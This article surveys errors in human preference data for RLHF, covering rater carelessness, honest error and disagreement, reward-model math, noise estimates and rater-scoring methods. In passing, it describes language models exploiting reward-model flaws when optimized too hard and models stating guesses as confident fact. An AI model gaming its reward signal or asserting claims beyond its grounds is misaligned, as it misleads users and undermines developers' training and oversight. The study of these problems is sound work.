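# Separating honest error from careless assertion in human feedback data

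## What a preference label records, and the ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary chatbot users, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The scores then guide the training of the language model itself. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several training stages, and AI judges supply some of the labels, though outsiders do not know what share. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (updated November 2026), reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive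 advantage.

Raters make mistakes for different reasons. One works hard at a difficult comparison and still reaches the wrong answer, and another clicks through fifty comparisons while watching television. Both can leave exactly the same entry in the dataset, which makes it hard for a developer to treat them differently, perhaps by giving the first clearer instructions and the second no further work.

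### From two answers to one label

Much of the public research on this problem uses a dataset called Anthropic-HH, or HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. A crowdworker typed a message to a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

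The interface also let workers mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, so "somewhat better" and "far better" became the same label. According to Lambert, other projects do this too. Each remaining record consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) formally defines preference data as this triplet, which does not record how long a rater spent, which facts the rater checked or why the rater chose that answer.

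"Chosen" is also a relative term. Both answers in a pair may be false, and the label then marks only the less bad one.

Some developers collect rankings instead of single choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, describes asking raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels, and each answer appears in eight of them. One answer misplaced through inattention can therefore make up to eight labels wrong.

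### What the reward model learns

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

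Training works backward from the raters' choices to the scores. The developer starts with a language model altered to produce a single number, and adjusts it to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. The label for B also produces a correction to the scores about 2.7 times as large. Labels that the current scores gave a low probability therefore change a reward model the most, and wrong labels are often among them.

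The formula allows for disagreement. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, a score difference of 1 fits the data well. But the formula has no term for the rater. The 27 people who chose B might have had careful reasons or clicked at random, and the fitted scores would be the same.

Ouyang and colleagues then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages large changes from the starting model, because optimizing too hard for the score begins to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the raters' judgments, right or wrong, affected the language model at this stage only through the scores.

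### Four routes to the same label

Suppose a user asks how a US presidential election works. Answer A explains that states appoint electors, adds "I think a candidate needs 270 of the 538," and expresses uncertainty about how two states split their votes. Answer B is fuller and sounds confident, but it puts the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. (B's figures come from a flawed answer by Anthropic researchers that appears in the paper by Bai and colleagues. Answer A is invented for this example.) The dataset shows that the rater chose B.

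The label could be an honest error, meaning a wrong judgment by someone who made a reasonable effort to get it right. In that case, the rater read both answers, remembered the number 270 from election nights and found it in both. The rater also checked B's description of how states award their votes, which is accurate, and chose B as the clearer explanation, but missed that 270 is the number needed to win, not the total.

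A preference label could record a careless judgment, one made without the effort the task requires. For example, a rater might choose a response after four seconds because it is longer and sounds more confident. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will be right about half the time, but those correct labels are careless too, and checking them against the facts won't reveal that.

A rater judges in bad faith when they try to deceive, push a result, or pass off other work as their own judgment. A volunteer who wants the model to spread false information about voting might choose answer B because it is false. A paid worker might paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its pick.

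Finally, two careful raters may disagree without either making an error. Both notice the wrong numbers in B. One still prefers B because the user wanted to understand the process and B explains it better. The other prefers A because they consider a wrong figure about elections disqualifying. If the instructions asked only which answer was "more helpful", this is a legitimate disagreement about what matters more. Clearer instructions can settle it either way. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so choosing B could count as right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other.

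Some raters fit none of these descriptions because they have no opinion to report. Survey researchers call their responses "non-attitudes". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. People answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and response patterns shift sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Many rating tasks offer no such option, so a rater comparing two routine greetings has to pick one, and the resulting label looks like any other. The paper puts preferences that people form on the spot, based on whatever seems important at the time, in a separate category. These carry some information, but wording or ordering the options differently might have changed the choice. When Ghafouri and colleagues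 removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

A rater's explanation of a choice, even a fluent one, is weak evidence of how the rater decided. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and the justifications they gave matched genuine ones in length and timing. One participant had preferred a hedged, roughly right account of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". When shown the rival answer, which was confident and contained factual errors, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The justification page didn't show the two answers side by side, so a missed swap doesn't prove that the original choice was careless.

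### Care in judging and care in answering

So far "care" has meant the rater's care. The model's answer can also be careful or careless, regardless of how careful the rater was. A careless assertion is a claim that a model states with more confidence than its grounds support, whether or not the claim is true. Answer B would still have been careless if its number of electors had been right, because the model guessed the number and stated it as fact.

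The care a rater takes can easily differ from the care shown in the answer they prefer. The diligent rater who missed the error in B produced a label that rewards careless assertion, while a rater who clicked on A without reading produced one that rewards an honest hedge. Removing every inattentive rater from a dataset would therefore not guarantee labels that favor careful answers.

When collecting Anthropic's preference data, Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only helpful and honest responses. But they did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Many of these raters may have been careful enough for the task they were given, even though they rewarded made-up sources. How much effort counts as reasonable depends partly on the person who designs the task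 and sets the pay, and if the standard is low, raters can reward careless assertions without being careless themselves.

Hedging can also be careless. Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among the mistakes their models still made. A hedge is useful when it matches the uncertainty. In answer A, "I think" was a little more cautious than needed for the claim about the 270 electors, but appropriate for the claim about the two states that split their votes.

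### How often labels appear to be wrong

The simplest evidence is how often people agree. Raters in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the Anthropic project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Participants in the experiment by Wu matched the existing Anthropic-HH labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. These numbers do not translate directly into error rates. Two raters would agree 72.6% of the time if every comparison had a right answer and each rater independently missed it on about 16% of items, but they could also agree that often if they made no mistakes and their tastes differed on enough of the pairs.

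Researchers have since tried to estimate the number of wrong labels directly. One early attempt, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), compared the Anthropic-HH labels with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. For 7.11% of labels, all eight models scored the rejected answer higher. For another 18.66%, only one to three models scored the chosen answer higher. Together, these two groups make up just over a quarter of the dataset, including about 39% of the harmlessness data and 21% of the helpfulness data.

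"Wrong" here means that a committee of other models disagreed with the label. The researchers acknowledge that those models may not match real human preferences, which is a serious caveat for this subject. If the models all tended to score confident prose higher, a rater who chose the hedged answer about electors would look unreliable.

To find out what lay behind the disagreements, the team drew 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and gave them to three new annotators. These annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", which the original workers could not. The team then sorted the problem cases into six sources of unreliability:

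| Source of unreliability | Label contradicted by all eight models and by the new annotators | Both answers bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
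| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the first row describes a plain mistake. The rows on subjective questions, criteria and thresholds mostly describe legitimate disagreement, and the last two describe raters who had to choose an answer when neither deserved to be chosen. The headline figure of "over 25%" therefore overstates what the study established about error. Even if the 64% applied to every label that all eight models rejected, clear mislabeling in that group would be under 5% of the dataset. The study did not separately count labels with low but not zero agreement, and 40 comparisons per group is a small sample.

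The term "mislabeling" also doesn't specify how the mistake happened. In one comparison, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggested talking to the dog to find out what it needs, and the rejected one suggested a bed and some toys. All eight reward models scored the rejected answer higher. The original worker may have misread the screen, clicked without looking, or found the chosen answer funny.

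Later cleaning methods have the same limitation. Yeh and Li tested 13 of them, several of which use a second opinion from an AI judge or a vote among reward models. Another method trains reward models on the dataset itself and marks a percentage of labels as incorrect, starting with those where the chosen answer's advantage is smallest. The experimenter sets this percentage of "error" in advance. Yeh and Li tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent and reported whichever gave the best results.

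A more recent set of estimates comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels likely to be mistaken:

| Dataset | Source of the judgments | Items | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
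| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Much of the tenfold gap between the estimated error rates for HH-RLHF and HelpSteer probably comes from the scoring method rather than from careless raters. Pan and colleagues score each answer on its own, without comparing it with its rival. Their 321,600 HH-RLHF items are about twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic described, which suggests that each comparison was entered as two separate answers, one chosen and one rejected. But a good answer can lose to a better one. Viewed alone, it appears mislabeled, so a program that searches for inconsistency may flag it even though the rater chose correctly. This problem hardly arises in the three datasets with low estimates, because their labels come from scores for individual answers, such as a helpfulness rating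 from 0 to 4.

A low estimate doesn't guarantee quality either. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

Pan and colleagues name fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise as likely causes of noisy labels. All three are plausible, but the paper's data doesn't measure any of them.

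## Inferring a rater's attention from the labels alone

A single label doesn't show how much effort the rater made, but a long run of labels from the same person might, because someone who clicks at random will agree with other raters less often than someone who reads the answers. Statisticians have used this fact for almost fifty years to grade raters without an answer key, usually to recover the right labels from an unreliable group. Their methods do this well but are much worse at showing why a rater scored badly, which a developer needs to know to tell honest error from carelessness.

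### Error rates without an answer key

Patient records contain mistakes, and often nobody can establish the truth afterwards. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the truth. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and explains that many later methods build on this one.

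In this approach, every rater has a table of error rates. For a choice between two answers, A and B, the table needs only two numbers: how often the rater picks A when A is better, and how often the rater picks A when B is better. A perfect rater has 100% and 0%. A rater who flips a coin has 50% and 50%, and one who always picks A has 100% and 100%. Whenever the two numbers are equal, the rater's labels carry no information about which answer is better.

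Anyone who knew the true answers could work out the raters' error rates, and anyone who knew the error rates could make a good guess at the true answers, but both are unknown. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates each in turn. It can begin with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote on each item, and use that guess to estimate every rater's error rates. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and estimates the error rates again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

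Suppose we currently estimate that one rater chooses correctly 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B, so the majority vote is B. But the first rater's vote favors A by 9 to 1, while the other two favor B by only 1.5 to 1 each. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the combined odds are 4 to 1 for A, or a probability of 80%. When we next estimate the raters' accuracy, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct choice on this item, and the others get 0.2 each.

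Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby but not the best overall, so a poor first guess can lead to wrong grades.

The calculation also assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Shared misconceptions violate this assumption. In the election example, suppose eight of ten careful raters remember the number 270, miss that answer B misuses it, and choose B. The algorithm starts from the majority view that B is better and raises the estimated error rates of the two raters who caught the mistake. If many items are like this one, the raters who check facts most carefully end up with the highest estimated error rates.

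### Adding effort to the calculation

An error rate measures accuracy rather than effort, and a high one can have many causes. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) tried to model effort directly in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. Their program, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), assumes that for each label the rater either tries and gives the true answer, or is "spamming" and picks a label by a personal habit, such as "always the first option" or "half and half". An EM loop estimates the habit and θ, the share of items on which the rater tries.

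MACE's assumption that people who try are always right is false. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not match the reality of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace for small online tasks where their data came from, but it keeps the calculation simple enough to work without known answers. As a result, MACE treats every honest error as spam. Suppose a rater reads every pair with care and is right 80% of the time. If MACE assumes that spammers pick each label half the time, it treats this record as real effort on 60% of the items and random guesses on the other 40%, half of which are right. A rater who actually ignored 40% of the items and guessed would get the same score.

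The study of MACE measured raters' accuracy but not how hard they tried. On three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers, trust scores from the best version of MACE had correlations of 0.90 to 0.91 with the share of items each rater got right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other raters. MACE also recovered the correct label more often than a majority vote on two of the tasks, by three percentage points on one and one point on the other. In simulations, MACE handled spammers who clicked at random better than spammers who always chose the first option, a difference that matters for real data.

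Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, modeled effort and expertise separately for ratings on a five-point scale, such as how relevant a web page is to a search. They assumed that raters who try give ratings around the true value, that more expert raters come closer to it, and that a spammer's ratings are unrelated to it. If a page deserves a 5, a diligent novice will often give it a 4, while a spammer clicking at random is as likely to give it a 1 as a 4.

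Near misses like these separate low skill from low effort, but a choice between two answers doesn't have any, because the label is either right or wrong. Even with a five-point scale, part of the problem remained. Rater expertise and item easiness enter the calculation only as a product, so a wide scatter of ratings could mean weaker raters or harder items. Lakshminarayanan and Teh had to set their assumptions about difficulty in advance to tell which.

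### Attentiveness in chatbot users

The methods so far need several people to judge the same item, but chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, which nobody else sees. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes grading these users by having two different language models write the two answers. If the public as a whole prefers model A's answers, a user who shows no preference for A may not be reading the answers.

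They put this into a formula with two quantities. The first, μ, is the rate at which attentive people prefer model A over model B. The second, η, is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who flips a coin to 1 for someone who always judges properly:

P(choose A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60%, and a coin flipper 50%.

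Cai and Li use the EM loop again, but here the hidden quantity is each user's attentiveness instead of the true answer to each item. The algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, such as 60% casual and 40% attentive. It uses each user's count of A's to calculate how probable each level of attentiveness is for that user. It then revises the overall guess to match those probabilities and repeats. Cai and Li prove that if μ is known, the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and labels grow.

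The developer can then drop the least attentive users. In a test of this, Cai and Li kept the 80% with the highest estimated attentiveness and used their labels for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model beat its own earlier version:

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users kept | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
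|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality but had no effect when the same model wrote both answers. In the second case μ is 0.5, so under the formula all raters choose A half the time, whether or not they are attentive. Most preference datasets resemble this last row, because developers usually draw both answers from the same model. A very large quality gap also has a drawback, since an obviously bad answer makes a poor training example. Cai and Li judge the middle row the best compromise.

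With a different set of prompts, the gain from filtering depended on how attentiveness varied across users. When a fifth of users labeled mostly at random and the rest were almost fully attentive, filtering raised the win rate from 67% to 73%. When attentiveness varied smoothly from user to user, filtering raised the win rate from 67% to 68%.

Cai and Li used only simulated users, 400 of them with 50 labels each. 80% of the time, a simulated user with η = 0.8 picked the answer that a reward model scored higher, and otherwise it chose at random. The inattentive users therefore behaved exactly as the formula assumes, and the attentive users all shared the reward model's preferences. The experiment is a fair test of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show much about what would happen with real people who disagree.

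### What 52 picks in 100 can mean

Suppose μ is 0.7 and a user has picked A in 52 of 100 comparisons. If the user judged attentively throughout, the chance of any particular sequence of 52 A's and 48 B's is 0.7^52 × 0.3^48. If the user flipped a coin each time, the chance is 0.5^100, which is about 1,100 times larger. So if coin flippers and attentive users are equally common, this user is about 1,100 times more likely to be flipping coins than judging attentively. If only one user in a hundred flips coins, the odds fall to about 11 to 1.

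With ten comparisons, the same calculation gives very little evidence of whether a user is attentive. A user with 6 picks in 10 is about as likely to be a coin flipper as an attentive judge (the ratio is 1.02). Five picks favor coin flipping by 2.4 to 1, and seven favor attention by 2.3 to 1. A bigger difference between the language models would help a great deal. If μ were 0.98, 6 picks in 10 would favor coin flipping by about 6,900 to 1.

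A user's attention can also fall between coin flipping and full attention. A half-attentive user would pick A 60% of the time, and the 52 observed picks are only 3.4 times as likely under coin flipping as under half-attention. One hundred labels are enough to rule out a perfect judge, but they are consistent with a wide range of attentiveness.

A careful user with unusual tastes can also be mistaken for a coin flipper. Model A writes full, confident answers, which most people like, and model B writes shorter ones with more hedges. This user reads every pair, checks the claims and chooses B whenever A's answer is more confident than it should be, which happens in 48 of the 100 comparisons. The count is again 52, and the odds are again 1,100 to 1 in favor of coin flipping. No further analysis of the count can correct this, because both users have the same one. In the formula, a fully attentive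 user prefers A as often as the population does, so close attention to something most people ignore registers as inattention.

The estimate is even worse for a user with a stronger minority taste. A user who picks A only 30 times in 100 is almost certainly choosing on purpose, since a coin flipper would get 30 or fewer about once in 25,000 attempts. But η can't go below 0, so the best estimate for this user is no attention. Someone who deliberately chooses the worse answer would get the same estimate, so the formula also can't separate bad faith from an honest minority view.

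The user's questions could also be the cause. Perhaps model A is better at most things but no better at programming, and this user asks only about programming. Cai and Li acknowledge that their formula assumes everyone asks similar questions, and suggest estimating μ separately for each topic.

The formula can also make the opposite error and mistake a careless user for an attentive one. If A's answer is longer in 70 of 100 comparisons, a user who never reads the answers and always clicks on the longer one picks A 70 times and looks perfectly attentive. The formula detects random carelessness, but real carelessness may well follow a habit.

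### Why more labels do not settle the question

Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it predict the same data. Cai and Li give an example from their own method. Suppose μ, the probability that A's answer is better, is 0.6 and every user is fully attentive. Each user then chooses A with probability 1/2 + 1 × 0.1, or 60%. If μ is instead 1 and every user has an attentiveness of 0.2, the probability is 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 60%. In the first case the users are careful and the two models are close in quality. In the second, A's answer is always better but most of the labels are coin flips. Collecting more labels would not distinguish the two cases, because attentiveness and the gap between the models affect the data only through their product.

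The tie does not change the ranking of users. Halving every user's attentiveness and doubling the distance between μ and 1/2 leaves the same people at the top. A developer who only wants to drop the bottom fifth can therefore do so without knowing μ, but won't know whether those people were careless or just slightly less attentive than an excellent group.

Breaking the tie requires information from outside the users' labels. Cai and Li describe two sources. One is prior knowledge. A developer who knows that the models are too close in quality for μ to exceed 0.7 can rule out the version with μ = 1. The other is a separate estimate of μ from a sample of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts who are known to be careful. Cai and Li suggest that a few tens of samples are enough, which seems optimistic when the models are close. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.6, the estimate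 will typically be off by about 0.07. An estimate of 0.67 would make a fully attentive user look about 60% attentive. The experts' labels also reflect their own tastes, which may differ from the users'.

Even an exact value for μ leaves a second ambiguity, between effort and skill. Suppose A's answer is always better and a user picks it 60% of the time. The user may have read one pair in five and flipped a coin for the rest. Or the user may have read every pair closely, seen the difference in one pair in five, and guessed at the others. The formula gives η = 0.2 in both cases. The first user is careless, while the second is making honest errors and might do much better with training or easier material.

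Other evidence can separate these two users. A careful person with little expertise should still do well on comparisons that anyone can judge, while a person who isn't reading will fail those as often as the hard ones. Checking this requires items with known answers, or at least known difficulty. Repeated items and records of time spent could also help. The text of the answers may be enough to identify unusual tastes. A user who consistently prefers hedged answers leaves a pattern that someone choosing at random doesn't, but so does a user who always clicks on the longer answer. Cai and Li's method uses only the counts, and they note that including the prompts and answers might improve it.

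### Filtering spam from two real datasets

This would matter less if real spammers labeled at random and careful raters mostly agreed. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on real raters. They needed datasets that kept the labels from known spammers, which most projects throw away. Of the 22 datasets they considered, two were usable.

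The first, DICES-350, comes from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues' *DICES Dataset* (2023) and contains safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The second comes from Huang, Fleisig and Klein's *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), for which they surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about their working conditions.

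| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Items, all answered by every rater | 350 conversations | 16 questions |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Raters marked as spam | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Main evidence of spam | Very short times, or one label for every conversation | Required free-text answers |

Fleisig and colleagues compared three ways of scoring raters, with random scores as a baseline. The first was MACE's estimate of θ. The second was each rater's average Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance. The third was the worker quality score from CrowdTruth, a set of measures that Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) designed in *CrowdTruth 2.0* for tasks on which people reasonably disagree.

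CrowdTruth starts by giving every rater and every item a perfect score. It then rescores each item by how much raters agree on it, and each rater by how closely they match the others, both individually and as a group. Disagreement on an ambiguous item lowers a rater's score less, and disagreement from a low-scoring rater counts less toward an item's ambiguity. Because the scores depend on each other, the program recalculates them until they stabilize. This protects raters who differ on questions that divide everyone, but not a rater who sees a problem that nearly everyone else missed.

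For each method, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring raters a few at a time and checked how well the split matched the known spammers. The baseline was removing nobody, which classifies 85% of raters correctly in DICES-350 and 81% in the Mechanical Turk survey. No method beat the baseline in the survey. In DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed less than 10% of raters, with the best results at 2% to 4%, or no more than five people. CrowdTruth and random removal quickly fell below it.

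The filters also changed the data. Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer to each question after filtering with the average among raters not marked as spam. In the Mechanical Turk survey, the two averages stayed close until a method had removed about 5% of raters, then diverged. In DICES-350, they diverged much sooner with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. All three methods tended to reduce the variety of answers to each question, CrowdTruth most of all, because they were removing genuine raters with minority opinions and leaving spammers in place.

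The researchers found the reason when they looked at how much each rater's own answers varied. Most spammers were indistinguishable from other raters. The few who stood out were less random than the others because they kept giving the same answer.

Tests with simulated spammers gave the results this would predict. All three methods did well against spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE identified these spammers perfectly in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave it looked like an expert.

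Agreement is a poor test here because a careless rater can score well on it. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the ratings are "safe", so a rater who clicks "safe" every time will match about 60% of other people's ratings, while one who clicks at random among the three options will match only about a third. Kappa's failure is harder to explain, since by the standard formula a rater who always gives the same answer scores zero against anyone whose answers vary.

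How far these findings can be trusted depends on how the original researchers identified spam. Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters by hand, partly for giving every conversation the same label, so the finding that detectable spammers in DICES-350 are unusually repetitive is partly circular. The survey avoids this problem, but the repetitive group is also harder to see there. Huang and colleagues found that the free-text answers exposed people who might have gone unnoticed in a task with only ratings. They dropped 59 responses, including incomplete surveys as well as spam. None of the flagged raters in either dataset had admitted to spamming, and Fleisig and colleagues accept that some of the flags may be wrong. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

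DICES-350 also includes labels from safety experts, who judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when most of the crowd had called them safe. A rater who agreed with the experts on those conversations was in the minority, and a score based on agreement with other raters would count that against them.

Neither dataset contains preference labels, in which a fixed habit can look like random choice. If the interface shuffles the two answers, a person who always clicks on the left chooses each model's answer about half the time, as a coin flipper would. The habit is easy to spot if the developer recorded which answer was on the left, but a dataset that stores only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer has lost that information.

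Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with such methods, which is at most 6 people in DICES-350 and 10 in the survey. Even if every removal were correct, 13 of the 19 flagged raters in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey would remain. To find the rest, the researchers suggest using evidence other than the labels, such as time spent and answers to test questions.

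## Checks that look beyond the label

Showing a rater the same pair twice is one of the cheapest ways for a developer to collect evidence that labels alone don't contain. Suppose three raters all chose answer B, the confident but wrong account of US presidential elections. The first made an honest error about the familiar number 270. The second clicked at random. The third always picks the longer answer, which was B. A week later, each rater sees the pair again with the answers' positions swapped. The first will probably make the same mistake and choose B. The second has an even chance of choosing B. The third will choose B again because it is still longer.

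A sincere mistake is therefore usually repeated, and so is a lazy rule, but a random answer often isn't. Repeats can expose a rater who clicks at random, but they can't separate a diligent rater from one with a habit. Other checks fill some of the gaps:

| Check | Honest error | Random answering | Fixed rule | Legitimate disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy known-answer item | Usually passes | Fails about half the time | Passes if the rule happens to fit | Passes, unless the "known" answer is a matter of taste |
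| Repeated pair, sides swapped | Usually the same choice | Same choice half the time | Same choice for "longer", opposite choice for "always left" | Usually the same choice |
| Response time | Normal | Often short | Often short | Normal |
| Long runs on one side | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes for "always left", no for "longer" | Only by chance |
| Written reason | May reveal the mistake | Vague or irrelevant | Vague, or states the rule | May reveal different priorities |

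Much of the evidence on these checks comes from survey research, where people who answer without paying attention to the questions are called careless responders.

### Known-answer items

Known-answer items in surveys are often absurd statements, such as "I have never used a computer", or instructions to choose a particular option. A preference task can include a pair in which one answer is plainly broken. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical answers in a task where people rated how similar two AI answers were.

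In *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024), Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues compared such items with less visible checks. In the first of five experiments, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a candidate for promotion and rated the candidate's personality on 60 statements. The researchers asked one group to answer honestly, another to answer carelessly in the last third of the survey, and another to answer carelessly throughout. They told both careless groups to finish quickly without getting caught. The survey also contained three absurd statements.

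The researchers then set each check's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the careful group. The table shows how many careless people each check caught:

| | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three absurd statements | 35% | 47% |
| Indirect measures combined | 69% | 73% |

The indirect measures used response times and patterns in the ordinary answers, such as whether a person gave similar ratings to statements with similar meanings. The absurd statements appeared at random points, so on average only one of the three fell in the last third, where the second group had stopped paying attention.

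When most people are careful, a 5% rate of false accusations can still produce many mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 people are careless throughout, the absurd statements would catch 47 of them and wrongly flag 45 careful people. The combined measures would catch 73 and also wrongly flag 45. That advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have fitted the combined score to the same people they tested it on. All the careless participants had also been instructed to be careless, and people who lose interest on their own may behave differently.

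Careful people can fail these items too. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Curran and Hauser in which some participants read a check item aloud and still didn't give the expected answer. In preference tasks, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out, many comparisons have no true label, so a "known" answer that reflects the developer's own priorities will count against careful raters who have different ones.

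A check with only two possible answers is also easy to pass by luck. On ten easy items, a coin flipper will get at least nine right only about 1% of the time, but a rater who pays attention half the time and guesses otherwise will do so about 24% of the time. Adding some hard items helps separate effort from skill, because a careful novice will do much better on the easy items than on the hard ones.

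### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose repeated pairs as an alternative to expert inspection, in which a senior rater labels a sample of the same comparisons and the company counts how often the two agree. They use the attentiveness number η from the previous section and add δ, which measures how unstable a fully attentive rater's choices are:

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

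If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater makes the same choice on 95% of repeats, a rater with η = 0.8 on 86%, and a coin flipper on 50%.

The formula for agreement with an expert is similar, but it replaces (1 − δ) with a measure of how closely the expert's preferences match the rater's. This measure is usually smaller than (1 − δ), because two careful people differ more than one careful person does from week to week. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 85% of careful people, including experts, would favor the same one. A fully attentive rater would then agree with the expert 74.5% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 would agree 69.6% of the time. The gap between these two raters is now 5 percentage points instead of 9, so it takes more labels to detect.

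Liu and colleagues estimate that expert inspection needs 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error rate on three public datasets. It needs far fewer on a fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. These estimates are optimistic because they assume an inspector who knows exactly what share of the population prefers each answer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would have to recheck a few hundred of them, so hiring the experts to do the labeling could be just as practical.

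The number of repeats needed depends on δ, so Liu and colleagues give no single figure. If the company in the example above wants to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one with η = 0.8, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the formulas imply roughly 110 repeats or 900 expert labels.

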